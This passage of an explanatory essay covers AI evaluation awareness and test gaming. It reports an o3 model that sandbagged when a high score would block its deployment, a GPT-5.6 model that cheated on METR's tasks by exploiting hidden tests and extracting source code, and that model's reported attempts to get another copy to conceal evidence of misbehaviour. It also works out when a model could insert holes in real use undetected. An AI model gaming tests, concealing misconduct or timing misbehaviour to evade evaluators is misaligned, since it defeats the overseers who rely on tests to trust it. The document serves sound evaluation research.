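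A few clues can undo the tester's advantage. Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that sometimes sees proof of whether it is being tested. Suppose that one real task in 1,000 contains such proof and no test does. If the assistant misbehaves only when it sees the proof, it will pass every test and then have about ten safe opportunities in 10,000 uses. Without clues, it had only a 37% chance of getting that many. With 10,000 tests, proof in one real task out of 10,000 would be enough to make it wait.

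If 99% of the tests are recognisable as tests and real tasks never look like tests, the 1,000 tests deter the assistant no better than 10 unrecognisable ones would. Its best strategy is then to write a hole in a tenth of the tasks that don't look like tests. Its chance of passing is still about 37%, but it leaves about 1,000 holes after release instead of ten. A few realistic tests can therefore be worth more than many recognisable ones. Keeping tests realistic is hard because AI systems learn from much of the internet, which may include descriptions of the tests.

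All of this assumes that the company can recognise a hole. If the assistant can write holes that nobody notices, or that look like honest mistakes, it can write them in both tests and real tasks.

### What models write about being tested

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to tell that it is being tested. It is sometimes visible in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, describes early signs of it in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). He says that in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it might be facing a test.

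*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides the clearest measurement of a rise in how often a model mentions being tested. It examines a part of o3's training at OpenAI that rewarded success at difficult tasks and came before any safety training. The share of alignment test runs in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though none of the training tasks were alignment tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero, but the model increasingly wrote about how someone might grade or monitor its work, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call "metagaming".

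Deterrence in the earlier example would still hold if the agent recognised only 20.6% of tests. Even if it never mistook a real case for a test, each remaining case would still have about a 25% chance of being a test, well above the 10% threshold. The agent would have to recognise about 74% of the tests before misbehaving became worthwhile. But 20.6% is a poor estimate of the model's real ability, because the model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Hobbhahn asks how far anyone can trust the other 80% of the results.

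A model can also recognise a test without exploiting it. In many of the alignment tests, the model's rate of misbehaviour rose or stayed high as training went on, whereas it should have fallen if the model was using its awareness to look good. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that models sometimes guess wrongly what a test rewards. For example, a model may conclude that it should follow a dangerous instruction when the test rewards refusing it.

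Other results look more strategic. In one test for deliberate underperformance, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a high score would block its deployment. The model's remarks about the evaluation became more common during training, but not when a low score would block deployment, so its reasoning depended on the consequences of its score. The rate of misbehaviour on this test was 1.7% at the end of the capability training and 10.8% in the released o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the consequences for deployment seem to explain this at least partly. Even so, the model didn't underperform in most runs, and it didn't have to work out for itself that it was being tested.

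Hobbhahn reports an experiment that comes closer to showing cause and effect. A model misbehaved covertly more often when researchers deleted its remarks about being tested from its chain of thought, and less often when they inserted such remarks. He also describes work by Anthropic in which suppressing some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals for fake or suspicious content reduced its remarks about tests and increased its misbehaviour. So a model's good behaviour in a test can depend partly on its belief that it is being tested. Neither experiment shows that the models planned to behave differently after release, and Hobbhahn says questions about causality remain in Anthropic's case.

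Good behaviour in a test can be just as hard to interpret. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% at the end of capability training to 0.7% in the released o3, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its reasoning about the graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to tell which.

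Metagaming also appears in real use, though rarely. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding assistant inside the company, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The model did not show in any of these cases that it knew it was in real use. This is mildly reassuring, because a model that patiently waits for proof of real use must be able to recognise that proof. But this evidence has the same weakness as the 20.6% figure, since a model could recognise real use and not write it down.

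### A score that depends on what counts as cheating

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, tried to measure the length of programming tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete (METR, 2026). METR reports a 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model finishes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

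The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. For example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests for its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had evaluated using the same standard software. The resulting estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

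| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judges from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model's software abilities aren't far beyond those of the best existing systems.

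The cheating behind the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours aims at a higher score, whereas a model that wanted to seem harmless would aim for a lower one, so the gap isn't good evidence that the model was hiding its abilities. This kind of cheating also doesn't require a plan beyond the task, and METR notes that the wording of the prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But METR also observed that the model reasoned about its test environment and understood its situation well, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Concealment is better evidence of strategic behaviour than cheating is, but the reports of it came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says that it understood the review to be about confidential information, and that the review didn't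 change its conclusions.

METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggests OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. Ruling this out would take deep access to a developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't get in an ordinary pre-release test.
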